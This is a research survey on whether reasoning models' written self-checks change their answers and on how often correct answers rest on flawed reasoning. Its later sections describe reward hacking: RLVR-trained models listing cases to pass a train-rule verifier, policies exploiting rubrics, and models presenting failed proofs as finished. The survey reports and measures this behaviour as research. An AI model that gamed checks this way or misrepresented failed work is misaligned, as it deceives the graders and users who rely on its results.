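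Other results show that models can check their work without this language. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal states instead of written words. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another, and 52% of these switches ended at the correct answer.

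This language can still carry information where a model uses it. *OPD-Aha* (2026) followed a model as it learned to answer questions about images by imitating a teacher. Reflection words became more likely everywhere at first, then mainly just before a reflection.

Kou and colleagues tested this in OLMo-3 by giving it partly finished solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted at the end. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences after 47% of the errors and 20% of the correct steps. After reinforcement learning, those rates rose to 74% and 25%. The word had become a better signal of an error, though it also appeared more often after correct steps.

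## Do written self-checks change the answer?

Most written self-checks don't change the answer. When a reasoning model goes back over an answer, it usually confirms that answer, whether it is right or wrong. Checks in the middle of a derivation seem to correct more mistakes.

Researchers have tested self-checks in three ways:

- **Before and after.** They compare the model's answer just before a check with its answer just after.
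- **Alteration.** They remove the check or change its content, and see whether the answer moves.
- **Training.** They train models on solutions with more or less checking, and compare the results.

When a model's answer is already right, a careful check leaves it unchanged, and so does an empty one, so comparing the answers before and after the check can't distinguish the two. Changing the numbers in the check sometimes can, because if the model relies on the check, what it writes next should change too.

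### Before and after a check

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, gave before and after checking their work. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each solution and listed every line that contained a possible final answer, without judging whether it was right. People reviewed 426 of these candidate answers and accepted 94%. A rule-based verifier marked each candidate right or wrong.

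In this study, a *reflection* is the text between one candidate answer and the next. Suppose a solution to Ali's problem first reaches 81 by taking half of 100 to be 60, then rechecks the division and gets 71, then works backwards from 71 and gets 71 again. It contains three candidate answers and two reflections. The first reflection corrects a wrong answer, and the second confirms the right one.

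Over 90% of the reflections Kang and colleagues studied confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another or changed a right answer to a wrong one. The paper shows that split only in a chart, but accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first and final answers, so corrections must have outnumbered changes from right to wrong. The reflections used 17% to 48% of all tokens.

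The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. Counting the errors that remain when the model stops early is more informative. Kang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, using a small model to detect the first candidate answer and end the reasoning there. In a second version, another small model determined from the question whether to stop at the first candidate or the third.

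| Accuracy of Qwen3-8B (%) | Full reasoning | Stop at first answer | Stop at first or third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| Average of five benchmarks | 84.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| Tokens saved on average | – | 29.9% | 24.5% |

Stopping at the first answer raises the average error rate from 15.3% to 19.1%, so continuing removes about a fifth of the errors. It removes more than half of them on MATH-500 and about a sixth on AIME 2025. The small detector sometimes makes mistakes, so not all of this difference is due to reflection. Whether saving a quarter of the tokens is worth losing 2.9 points of accuracy depends on the use.

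### Corrected answers and spoiled answers

A check can do harm as well as good. If a is the model's accuracy before checking, c the share of wrong answers that the check corrects and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·c − a·s

This explains some apparently conflicting results. *REIN* (2026) trains a model to reflect on a draft answer and to decline to answer when the draft seems unreliable. Its reflections corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, instead made a small model reconsider. They let Qwen2.5-1.5B answer, then asked it again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Their published counts for MATH-500 give the second row of this table:

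| | Accuracy before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *REIN* | 76.7% | 11.0% | 0.9% | about +1.9 points |
| Forced reconsideration | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 points |

(The first row ignores any right drafts that the model withdrew by declining to answer.)

Forced reconsideration produced the larger gain, but it was as likely to change a given right answer as to fix a given wrong one. It raised accuracy only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more than about 51% of the time. *REIN*'s reflections corrected fewer errors but would still help a model that was right 90% of the time.

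*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Asking a model to reflect helped when most of its sampled answers were wrong, and often hurt when half or more were right. It helped more consistently on questions that people had rated hard.

### Changes of approach partway through

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro were mainly interested in changes of mind that occur without prompting. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle), and collected over a million solutions from different stages of training. GPT-4o labelled a solution as containing a *shift* only if it had a cue such as "wait" and also changed its strategy. In Ali's problem, a model might start by halving the combined $121, then write "wait, only Leila's money is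 halved" and start again. That is a shift, whereas "wait, let me add 21 and 50 again" is not.

Shifts appeared in 6.3% of solutions and did not become more helpful with training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, solutions with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. This comparison is misleading, because about five in six of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without one. The separate results are more useful:

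| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Solutions with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures don't show that shifts cause errors in mathematics, since a model may change approach more often when a problem is hard. Comparing solutions to the same problem reduced the gap in mathematics from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap could arise because a model is more likely to change approach in an attempt that has already gone wrong. The apparent benefit on crosswords was no longer statistically significant when attempts at the same clue were compared.

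The study also defines an "aha moment" more strictly. At earlier stages of training, the model must have nearly always failed the problem and shown few shifts. Its solutions with a shift must now be right more often than its solutions overall. Fewer than 2% of samples met this definition.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to rely on. The paper gives its rate of shifts on MATH-500 as 5% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. R1 also solved only about half of the problems, while the best models solve more than 95%, according to Kang and colleagues. R1 may therefore not have been reasoning as it normally does.

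### Changing the numbers in a check

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measure how much each step of a solution influences the answer. They stop the model after a step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached after its full reasoning. They then change the numbers in the step by 1, 2 or 3 and measure the probability again.

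They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A check of correct work is redundant by design, so a model that already has 71 from its earlier steps can ignore a damaged check. Damaging the earlier steps shows whether the check could have corrected the answer.

Suppose a solution to Ali's problem reaches 71 and adds the check "71 minus 21 is 50, which is half of 100." With invented probabilities, the test might give:

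| Probability of answering 71 (invented) | Original check | Check with changed numbers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier steps intact | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps changed | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The *True-Thinking Score* is the average size of the two differences, here (0.01 + 0.54)/2, or about 0.28. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step *decorative* if its score is close to zero, and use a cutoff of 0.005 or below to count them. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

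These shares cover all steps, and most of the decorative ones were intermediate calculations. The study shows that self-checks can be decorative, but it doesn't show that most are. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression, then checked the result by repeating essentially the same derivation. Changing the numbers in the check moved the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

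Sometimes a model doesn't use a check that would have helped. The researchers collected cases where the earlier steps contained errors, the check was correct, and the model still gave a wrong answer. They then shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with influential steps. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. But random shifts also changed 21% to 77% of answers in a related test, so part of the recovery may not depend on the particular direction.

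A step with a low score can still be useful. The test checks the answer immediately after the step, so it can miss a plan that only affects the answer much later. *Thought Anchors* (2025) avoids this by letting the model continue from different versions of a sentence and comparing the final answers. By that measure, sentences that plan or manage uncertainty, for example by backtracking, mattered more than sentences that calculate.

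In another test of the score, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy. After fine-tuning on solutions shortened this way, Nemotron3-Nano still scored 88% on a sample of MATH problems and used an average of 488 tokens instead of 732. The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but those figures give 33%.

Blocking the word "wait" is a cruder version of the alteration test. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) prevented models from writing "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words, and reported shorter reasoning with acceptable performance. A model can still check its work in other words, so this result doesn't show that checking is useless. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocked "wait" only where the model gave the word a low probability. It found that this removed many confirming reflections,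 and that necessary ones could still appear with different wording.

### Training on more checking

If most checks change nothing, it is unclear why models with long reasoning do better. Kang and colleagues investigated this by training models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. They took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six training sets by cutting the solutions off after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the set with the least.

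Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on sets of solutions that differed in length. Average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest solutions than after training on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflections for only 0.3, even though the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per solution. The researchers suggest that first answers improved because solutions with more reflection show the model several ways to solve the same problem.

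Since those training solutions mostly repeated a right answer, they gave the models few corrections to learn from. The researchers therefore built five more sets from about 6,000 problems for which they had both a solution that corrected a mistake and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of problems for which they used the correcting solution:

| Share of correcting solutions | Llama accuracy | Llama, wrong answers corrected next | Qwen accuracy | Qwen, wrong answers corrected next |
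| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Training on more examples of correction didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. One possible reason is that fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the whole solution, including the mistake before the correction. A solution also needed only one correction to count as an example, and might have contained many confirmations as well.

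Reinforcement learning showed the same pattern. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it raised them by 4.6 and 0.3 points. Training that specifically rewards correction may do better. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports improvements from such training, though its smallest models gained little.

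### Checks before there is an answer

The before-and-after test counts everything up to the first candidate answer as ordinary reasoning. If a model corrects an arithmetic slip before giving that answer, the test counts the benefit as a better first answer, not as an effect of reflection. Some of the first-answer gains in *First Try Matters* could therefore come from better checking.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined these earlier checks by dividing 1,260 solutions from five models into small steps and having Gemini models label how the steps relate to each other. On average, a solution contained 19 checks of a recent step and 6 checks of a final answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 84% of the corrections were valid, compared with 64% of the original steps. The corrections also led to a right final answer more often (20% compared with 5%).

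These figures cover only checks that led to an explicit correction, not the many that may have missed an error. "Valid" seems to mean that a step follows from the steps it relies on, since 64% of the original steps and 84% of the steps contradicting them couldn't otherwise both be valid.

Checks written after an answer may be worse than those written before it. *FoE* (2026) finds that models reflect less often and less deeply in later solutions to a problem than in the first, and that reflection removes few errors overall. This also helps reconcile Kang and colleagues' results with the Countdown experiment, where learning to verify and backtrack helped Llama a lot. In that game, comparing each attempt with the target is part of the search for an answer.

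Whether a self-check corrects an answer also depends on the kind of mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared some older models and found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. After up to three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and the DeepSeek model only 20%. The proposed explanation is that rereading exposes arithmetic slips but rarely a misunderstanding of the problem. For example, if a model misreads Ali's problem and halves $121, rechecking the division will give $60.50 again without revealing the misreading.

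Evidence from a model's internal activations suggests that reconsidering is at least related to real uncertainty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models, called probes, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from those activations. On MMLU multiple-choice questions, backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish, and 4.5% of the steps in all other responses.

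The paper's abstract says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large changes of belief, but a difference of about two to one doesn't support so strong a claim. The moments also didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. On easy questions, R1 often seemed to have settled on an answer long before its text revealed one. On harder science questions, the probe's accuracy rose as the written reasoning progressed, so the reasoning probably contributed more to the answer.

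### What can a grader infer from a check?

By Bayes' rule, a written check is evidence that an answer is correct only if the model writes checks more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Models also confirm wrong answers, so a grader that gives a lot of extra credit for a check may reward a model for confirming its own mistakes.

Pooling data across problems can make self-checks look more informative than they are. Kang and colleagues found that models reflect more on easy problems, which they also solve more often. A judge trained on such data could learn to associate checks with correctness even if no check ever changed an answer. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so problem difficulty is the same for all of them, and extra credit for checks would only encourage the policy to write more checks.

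The outcome of a check is more informative. In Lee and colleagues' data on mathematics and science, 78% of the steps that a reasoning model approved were correct, compared with 66% of those it was unsure about and 46% of those it rejected. A grader could examine a step more closely when the model expresses doubt about it. Rewarding approval is less safe, because a model can learn to write it after any step.

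## How often does a correct answer rest on flawed reasoning?

On grade-school problems, only a few percent of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning. On the hardest competition problems, the share was about half for open models from 2024, and two of the strongest models of 2025 lost 8% and almost 30% of their accuracy when graders also required a valid proof. Outcome rewards usually make sound reasoning more common, but they can make it less common when a flawed method reliably produces answers that the verifier accepts.

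Suppose a model is asked how many multiples of 4 lie between 10 and 50, and it writes: "The first is 8 and the last is 48. The difference is 40, and 40 divided by 4 is 10, so there are 10." The answer is right, but only because two errors cancel out. The first multiple in the range is 12, so starting at 8 makes the count one too high. Dividing the difference by 4 counts the gaps between the multiples instead of the multiples, which makes the count one too low. If the range started at 8, only the second error would remain, and the same method would give 10 instead of 11.

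To find out how common such solutions are, researchers collect solutions with right answers and have people or language models check the steps.

### Early measurements

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. For each version, annotators read the model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly and marked the first major mistake.

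| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a major mistake | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a learned reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% |

The low end of each range includes only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end includes those in which either did. The first two models got about the same number of final answers wrong, but the one trained only on final answers seems to have made more mistakes in the reasoning behind its correct answers. The ranges overlap, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

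The reward model in the third row was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it might be specific to GSM8K.

Two years later, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, measured the same thing on harder problems. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training checked solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models:

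| Problems | Solutions with right answers | Share with a flawed step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 51.8% |

The annotators counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three out of five annotators agreed on where the first error was. Agreement took longer on solutions with errors, so the discarded ones may have been flawed more often than the rest.

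The increase with difficulty is what one would expect if models reason soundly less often on hard problems. Let p be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, a the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, and b the chance that a flawed one does. (A sound solution can still fail, for example if the model miscopies its result.) The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning is then

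(1 − p)·b / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

As an invented example, if 90% of sound solutions and 30% of flawed ones reach the correct answer, then 25% of correct answers rest on flawed reasoning when half the solutions are sound, and 57% do when only a fifth are. The share rises even though each flawed solution is no more likely to reach the correct answer.

### Stronger models on hard problems

The best figures for stronger models come from Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*. They took 112 problems from MathArena, a benchmark that normally checks only final answers, and kept solutions whose final answers were correct. Thirteen judges, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, then graded the full arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required,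 and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

Across the corpus, two judges who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their errors are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so the true losses may be somewhat larger than reported.

Rates are higher on problems that invite lucky answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected 32 problems that a small model had sometimes answered correctly in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They gave these problems to four leading models, and people checked every solution with a right answer:

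| Model | Right answers | Flawed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

Some flaws are much more serious than others. One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy an equation. GPT-5 overlooked the possibility of a zero denominator while simplifying, an error that a strict teacher might mark down slightly. Claude found the right pair by trial, reported that some other values had failed, and declared that no other pair existed. Part of o4-mini's high rate may come from its short solutions, which left out steps that the annotators needed to see.

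### Miracle steps

The small model in that study was Qwen3-4B, trained with an outcome reward. Four annotators read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks and sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
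| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Follows confused steps with the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A *miracle step* is a jump from invalid or disconnected reasoning to a correct expression that nothing before it justifies. In one case, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and wrote the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. (Errors that cancel, as in the count of multiples of 4, belong with the irrelevant errors in this scheme.)

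Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer before it started to reason. To test this, they made it answer each problem without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

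The right answer appeared for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This fits the idea that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining and used them when a derivation failed. But the model could also have narrowed the range of possible answers by rough estimation, and the researchers describe the link to memorisation as a correlation.

### Rewarding the derivation with a rubric

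To discourage miracle steps, Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. They built the grader, which they call a Rubric Reward Model, in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a 10-point rubric for each training problem. The rubric has to accept any valid method, and it awards points for specific actions, such as checking a condition before using it or stating how one step leads to the next.
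2. Gemini scores many solutions against these rubrics. People checked 1,320 of its scores and found 12 too high and 7 too low.
3. A second copy of Qwen3-4B learns to predict the scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score|/10.

The policy then trained for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, with the predicted score as its reward. Mang and colleagues used two measures to compare it with the policy that had trained on final answers. *Pass@N* is the chance that at least one of N solutions has the right answer. *Verified Pass@N* also requires Gemini to find no flaw in that solution's reasoning.

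| AIME 2024, N = 1,024 | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@N | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@N | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The first row is calculated from the published gaps between the two measures. The rise in the verified score is equivalent to about 11 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The number of miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

The labels from human annotators show a smaller change in how often right answers were flawed:

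| Right answers, according to annotators | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy trained on outcomes | 251 | 152 | 38% |
| Policy trained on rubrics | 304 | 153 | 33% |

In this sample, rubric training increased the number of sound solutions by a fifth but left the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning almost unchanged. Among the flaws Gemini counted, neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer derivations have more places for a harmless slip.

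The 71% figure may also overstate the fall, because Mang and colleagues counted flaws only in solutions to which Gemini had given less than full marks on the rubric. A policy trained to score well on rubrics will probably have fewer such solutions, so part of the fall could come from excluding those with full marks. Solutions can be flawed despite full marks, as were 17.6% of those that the trained reward model scored 10 out of 10.

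Two solutions to the same problem illustrate the improvement. In the problem, each round of a process moves a point in three operations. Given the point's position after six rounds, the task is to find where it started. The policy trained on outcomes counted each operation as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer because this process returns every point to its starting place after two rounds.

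The policy trained on rubrics derived its answer soundly, by proving that two rounds cancel out and concluding that six do too. It then worked through all six rounds to check the answer. It reported that the check had succeeded, even though it had made an arithmetic error in the third round and a second error in the fourth that offset it.

Gemini's own errors affect the verified scores. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with the annotators' and found that it had rejected 93 of 555 sound solutions and accepted 9 of 304 flawed ones (3%). Even a 3% rate matters because a policy gets 1,024 attempts and needs only one accepted solution. If 50 of those attempts reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, Gemini would have a 78% chance of accepting at least one, assuming its errors are independent. Eight of the nine flawed solutions it accepted came from the policy trained on outcomes,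 so these errors probably don't explain the other policy's lead.

The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from Gemini, a much stronger model than the policy. The run was also short, and policies in other experiments have learned to exploit rubrics.

### What does an outcome reward do to sound reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that, under certain assumptions, an outcome reward favours sound reasoning even though it gives lucky and sound solutions the same score.

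The proof applies the algebra for openers and honest attempts to sound and flawed solutions, with p, a and b as before. Subtracting the average reward, p·a + (1 − p)·b, from each success rate and dividing by the standard deviation s gives the average advantages in a large group of responses:

- sound solutions: (1 − p)(a − b)/s
- flawed solutions: −p(a − b)/s

If a > b, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

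Take p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. The average reward is then 0.6 and s is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, so sound solutions have an average advantage of +0.61 and flawed ones −0.61. Individual solutions get something different:

| Solution | Share of responses | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, right answer | 45% | +0.82 |
| Sound, wrong answer | 5% | −1.22 |
| Flawed, right answer | 15% | +0.82 |
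| Flawed, wrong answer | 35% | −1.22 |

A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning gets +0.82, the same as a sound solution with the right answer. Flawed reasoning does worse overall only because it usually leads to a wrong answer.

This pressure disappears once every response to a question has the right answer, because all the advantages are then zero. That may explain why flawed reasoning persisted when Wen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training. But after 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning.

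### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Other researchers had found that a trained model beats its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but that the base model catches up or overtakes it when each gets hundreds. Some concluded that RLVR only increases how often a model finds solutions that its base model could already produce.

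Wen, Liu and colleagues replied that with hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach many right answers by luck. They introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. If a model writes G responses, of which c have the right answer and d also have sound reasoning, then

Pass@K = 1 − C(G − c, K)/C(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − d, K)/C(G, K)

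where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose three of eight responses have the right answer, but only one is sound. For K = 4, Pass@K is 93% and CoT-Pass@K is 50%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

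DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, checked the reasoning in each solution several times. The lead on AIME held even when a solution counted only if every check accepted it. The researchers also read some of the model's verdicts on the hardest problems.

This is still weaker evidence than human grading, because the judges in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* were poor at noticing altered numbers in long solutions. RLVR could also raise the score by making solutions look more plausible.

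### A shortcut that always passes

The proof depends on a > b, an assumption Wen, Liu and colleagues call *logical coherence*. They acknowledge that it can fail when a model's biases happen to produce right answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a task where a flawed method can pass every time.

The model receives descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car." A model can also answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which lists the cases without giving a rule. An ordinary verifier accepts both answers because it checks only whether the answer puts the given trains in the right groups.

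To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues test the same answer on a logically equivalent task. They rename every train and car but keep the properties, so train 0 becomes t1 and its car is still red. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it refers to train 0, a name that no longer exists. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one is a shortcut.

They gave 1,000 tasks of increasing difficulty to a range of models:

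| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts in the 250 hardest | Real rules found in the 250 hardest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

With the ordinary verifier, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on the hardest tasks, where it found a real rule only 3% of the time.

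Some shortcuts looked like general rules. GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has this car or that car, naming particular cars from the task. That answer works only for the trains on the list.

Helff and colleagues say that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that used shortcuts appears to have had RLVR, although this is only presumed for OpenAI's models. But OLMo-3 32B also had RLVR and used no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR, used a few.

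Helff and colleagues found more direct evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that checked answers on the renamed task. With the ordinary verifier, the rewards from both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary reward kept rising while the renamed-task reward levelled off, and the gap between them reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed-task verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

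The theorem assumes logical coherence, but that assumption fails in this result. Listing the cases always satisfies the ordinary verifier, while an honest search for a rule often fails on hard tasks, so a > b does not hold for this kind of flawed answer. Lists fail on the renamed task, so a > b holds again there.

A shortcut can also start to spread while a > b still holds on average. In this invented example, 5% of a policy's responses are lists:

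| Response | Share | Accepted | Average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound reasoning | 50% | 90% | +0.55 |
| Ordinary flawed reasoning | 45% | 30% | −0.70 |
| Listing the cases | 5% | 100% | +0.76 |

Together, the two kinds of flawed responses succeed 37% of the time, far less often than sound ones, so the theorem correctly predicts that flawed reasoning as a whole will become less common at first. But listing has the largest advantage, and as it replaces ordinary mistakes, the average success rate of flawed responses eventually rises above that of sound ones.

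In most mathematics problems, no single trick gives the right number every time, so it is reasonable to assume that a correct answer rests on coherent reasoning. This assumption is less safe when the model has memorised the answer, because a failed derivation can then still end in the right answer.

Developers can look for such shortcuts before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many deliberately faulty responses to see which ones it accepts. For instance, a programming verifier that runs only the visible tests can reward code that doesn't meet the task's requirements.

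### Grading whole proofs

If a problem asks for a proof, a model can't get full marks just by reaching the right answer. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models from 2025, and human judges accepted 43% of them. OpenAI's o4-mini solved almost 20% of the IMO shortlist problems. The models rarely admitted that they couldn't solve a problem, so a failed attempt usually looked like a finished proof.

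By 2026, the strongest models did well on much of university mathematics. For *QEDBench* (2026), experts graded proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and three other models. They found almost no failures on problems with a standard procedure, such as applying the residue theorem. Results in discrete mathematics varied widely between subfields. In analysis, proofs often averaged about 0.88 out of 1, but fewer reached the 0.9 needed to pass. The models had learned the form of advanced reasoning better than the exact implications it requires.

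Formal proofs, in which a program can check every step, show a larger difference between how well models handle single steps and whole arguments. In *ProofGap* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each filled 87.9% of the single gaps in existing proofs when given eight attempts. They completed only 21.4% and 13.9%, respectively, of the full exercises those gaps came from. Being able to justify each step separately is therefore not enough to write a complete formal proof, though failing to write one doesn't mean that a model's informal reasoning is wrong.

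Wrong proofs can also look better than right ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares the style of proofs by recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When models failed to solve a problem, they often wrote elegant but incorrect proofs. Including these would have raised the style ratings of weaker models, so Petrov and colleagues compared only solutions with the right answer and a complete argument. They used a model to filter the solutions, and it classified 93.5% of a sample of 200 correctly, judged against GPT-5.4 with people resolving the disagreements.

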